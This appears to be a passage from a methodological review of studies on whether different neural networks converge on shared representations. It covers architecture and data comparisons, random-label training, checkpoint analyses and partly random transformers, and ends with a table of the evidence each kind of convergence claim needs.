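To measure such effects, researchers can train networks in every combination of, say, two architectures and two datasets. They then compare pairs that share both, only one, or neither. If pairs with nothing in common score 0.35, pairs with the same architecture 0.45, pairs with the same data 0.55 and pairs with both 0.70, then sharing data matters more than sharing an architecture. Sharing both adds slightly more than the two separate gains combined. (These numbers are invented too.)

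Few groups can train that many large networks, so most studies look for existing models that differ in one respect. *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation* (Conwell, Prince and colleagues, 2024) made controlled comparisons of this kind among 224 models. According to the abstract of the preprint *Large scale benchmarking of diverse artificial vision models*, which also covers 224 models, convolutional networks and transformers predicted human brain responses almost equally well when other factors were held constant, and very different training objectives also made little difference.

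Using a similar approach, Mahner and colleagues found that architecture had no significant effect on universality among 64 models trained to classify the same ImageNet photographs. It also didn't matter whether models had learned from the standard ImageNet collection or a much larger version.

These results don't establish that the factors have no effect. The comparison of self-supervised objectives included only ten models, and a large apparent difference between two kinds of objective fell just short of significance after correction. The estimated effect of architecture was small, but its 95% interval reached 29% of the variance.

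The comparisons also don't show whether a convolutional network agrees with a transformer as much as with another convolutional network. A model's universality is its average agreement with all the other models, so equal averages show only that convolutional networks and transformers are equally typical of the collection. As a partial check, Mahner and colleagues rescored each model using only models from other architecture families. The ranking stayed much the same (a correlation of 0.83), but that could happen even if every score fell.

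The 25 single-task versions of ResNet-50 are perhaps the most informative group, because they have the same architecture and learned from the same images. The type of task explained about 60% of the variation in universality among the versions compared. Networks trained to name objects and scenes had the most universal dimensions, and those trained on two-dimensional image properties had the least universal. Average universality for each type of task ranged from 0.05 to 0.12, and the lower end is about the same as the 0.047 that untrained networks scored against the same models. So training on photographs is not enough to give a network the dimensions that most trained models share, and the task it learns also matters.

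Other studies compare networks that differ in several ways at once. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2025) examined hundreds of thousands of dimensions from networks with different architectures, tasks and training data, and found a set that the networks shared. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of its most universal dimensions had little effect on its similarity to human brain responses. A shared architecture is unlikely to explain these common dimensions because the networks were so varied, but the comparison can't show which part of their training networks must share to develop them.

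### Training on random labels

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) reports that image classifiers could fit completely random labels perfectly, with no change to the training settings. A network can therefore fit its training labels without learning what the pictures show. If two networks trained on random labels agree more than two untrained ones, the extra agreement comes from training on those images, not from the meaning of the labels.

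*What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2020) describes part of what such networks learn. After training, the filters of the first layer had the same principal directions as small patches of the images. The patches' variation along each of these directions is uncorrelated with their variation along the others.

For idealized data, a symmetry argument proves that each principal direction of the data is also a principal direction of the filters. Suppose the inputs are normally distributed around zero and the labels are random. Flipping the sign of one principal direction leaves the distributions of the inputs and the starting weights unchanged, and the labels don't depend on the inputs. Every possible training run therefore has an equally likely mirror image. The covariance between the filters' values along that direction and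 along any other principal direction must then equal its own negative, so it is zero, which is the condition for the flipped direction to be a principal direction of the filters.

The proof doesn't cover real labels, because flipping a direction would change which inputs look like dogs. But Maennel and colleagues saw the same alignment in networks trained on real labels. Their explanation is that a small patch, such as 3 by 3 pixels, contains almost no information about the label. If so, the shared structure in the first layer is learned from the data but has little to do with recognizing objects. It is also a property of the whole set of filters and is hardly visible in any individual one.

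The alignment can speed up later training. Networks that had first learned random labels usually learned a new task faster, even after the researchers scaled the weights back to their initial size. In a small network, drawing new filters at random from the learned covariance gave almost the same benefit. Under some settings, however, many units in the later layers stopped responding to new images, which slowed further training.

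Comparisons between networks fit this division between early and late layers. *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (2018) compared networks trained on true labels with networks trained on random ones. Early layers were equally similar in both groups, but in later layers the networks trained on true labels were substantially more similar to one another. Those trained on random labels were no more similar to each other than to a network that had learned the true labels. Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Neural Network Memorization Dissection*, summarize a similar result as "One way to Learn and N ways to Memorize".

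The 2018 comparison used a score based on canonical correlation, and such scores did badly when Kornblith and colleagues tested how well they matched layers across networks. Still, good evidence that networks learn universal features of objects would be agreement in later layers that exceeds the agreement between networks trained on random labels.

### Following agreement through training

Researchers can use published checkpoints to see when agreement appears during training, without having to train models themselves. *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) compared Pythia, a transformer, with Mamba, a language model that replaces attention with a fixed-size running summary of the text. It measured how much each token's 10 nearest neighbours overlapped between the two models. Pythia's neighbourhoods matched those of the fully trained Mamba after 5,000 steps,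 about 4% of Pythia's training.

The overall shape of Pythia's representations settled much later and never resembled Mamba's. A single direction dominates the activations of the fully trained Pythia, while Mamba's activations are spread more evenly across many directions. A checkpoint study that used only one measure would therefore have placed the agreement at a different point in training, or missed it.

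Token identity alone can produce some shared neighbours. Suppose a token occurs m other times in the sample, with m at least 10, and both networks place all those occurrences nearest to it but in unrelated orders. The networks will share 10/m of the ten nearest neighbours on average, or half if m is 20. An untrained transformer also preserves token identity, so the curve should include the network before training. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz include random initializations in their comparison.

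More training does not always increase agreement. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) examines networks that predict how a simulated environment will change. Between about 10 and 50 passes through the training data, agreement with a reference model rose slightly, fell or levelled off, depending on the model and the environment, though the models' ranking stayed broadly the same. A study that uses a single late checkpoint could report any of these trends as the general one.

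*Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.98 between brain alignment and task performance across the training checkpoints of an image model called MixNet-L. Any two quantities that rise steadily during training will correlate strongly, so this is weak evidence that one produces the other.

### Training only the embeddings

Researchers can also train one part of a network and leave the rest random. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) trained only the input and output embeddings of small transformers. The layers in between, including attention, kept their random weights.

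These transformers, with two layers and 1,024 units per layer, reached 100% accuracy on four tasks: adding numbers modulo 199, adding ten-digit numbers, checking whether parentheses balance, and finding the value that had followed a given marker earlier in a sequence. A fully trained LSTM of the same width reached 53% on the ten-digit sums. With 16 units per layer, the random transformers reached 1.3% on modular addition, while fully trained ones reached 97.2%.

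The partly random networks also resembled fully trained ones internally. For modular addition, the embeddings placed the numbers around a circle, where adding can work like turning a clock hand. For the marker task, the attention patterns looked like those of induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of a token and copy what came next. These results show that random middle layers can already supply much of the mechanism once the embeddings encode the inputs suitably. Finding circles and induction-like attention in two fully trained transformers therefore does not by itself show that training built the same circuit in both.

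The embeddings learned the circles from the task, so these results don't show that the circles are unlearned. Zhong and Andreas also leave open whether fully trained transformers use the same computations. On simple children's stories, the partly random network had a loss of 2.64, against 1.35 for a fully trained one (lower is better). A fully trained network with 32 units per layer instead of 512 did about as well as the partly random one, so the middle layers clearly learn a lot when they are trained.

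A network with no trained weights can still get information about a task from its prompt. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) proves that a suitable prompt can make a fully random transformer reproduce a standard statistical estimator, which predicts a value by averaging nearby examples. An untrained control should therefore receive the same ordinary text as the trained network, not a prompt designed for it.

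### What a convergence study should report

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists a mismatch between what researchers measure and what they claim as one of the ways interpretability goes wrong. The table below shows the evidence that some common claims about convergence need. Each claim also needs the evidence in the rows above it.

| Claim | What to report | If the model is too large to retrain |
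|---|---|---|
| The networks agree more than chance | The score, its shuffled distribution, and any search over layers or units | The same |
| The agreement goes beyond the inputs | The same analysis on the raw input and on simple descriptions of it | The same |
| Training produced the agreement | Untrained, mixed and trained pairs at each depth, with several draws and a ceiling | Fresh or re-randomized weights, with smaller models from the same family to estimate variation between training runs |
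| The networks learned it from the content of the data | Networks trained on random labels and on other data | Small-scale versions of both, plus published checkpoints |
| It doesn't depend on the design | Architecture, objective and data varied separately, with intervals for each effect | Public models that differ in only one respect |

A study should also describe what the networks share, for instance by having people label the most universal dimensions.

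The baselines in the first two rows take little compute, even for the largest models. The third needs substantial hardware when the model is very large, because it involves running the untrained network over thousands of inputs. Repeated training runs, random-label training and full combinations of designs usually require too much compute.

The substitutes also have weaknesses. Public models that seem to differ only in architecture often differ in training settings too. A series of checkpoints usually comes from a single seed. Results from small models may not carry over to larger ones, because agreement between untrained networks can change with width. Researchers should therefore test several sizes and check whether the gap between trained and untrained pairs grows or shrinks. If outsiders can reach a model only through a text interface, only its developer can run these comparisons on its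 activations.
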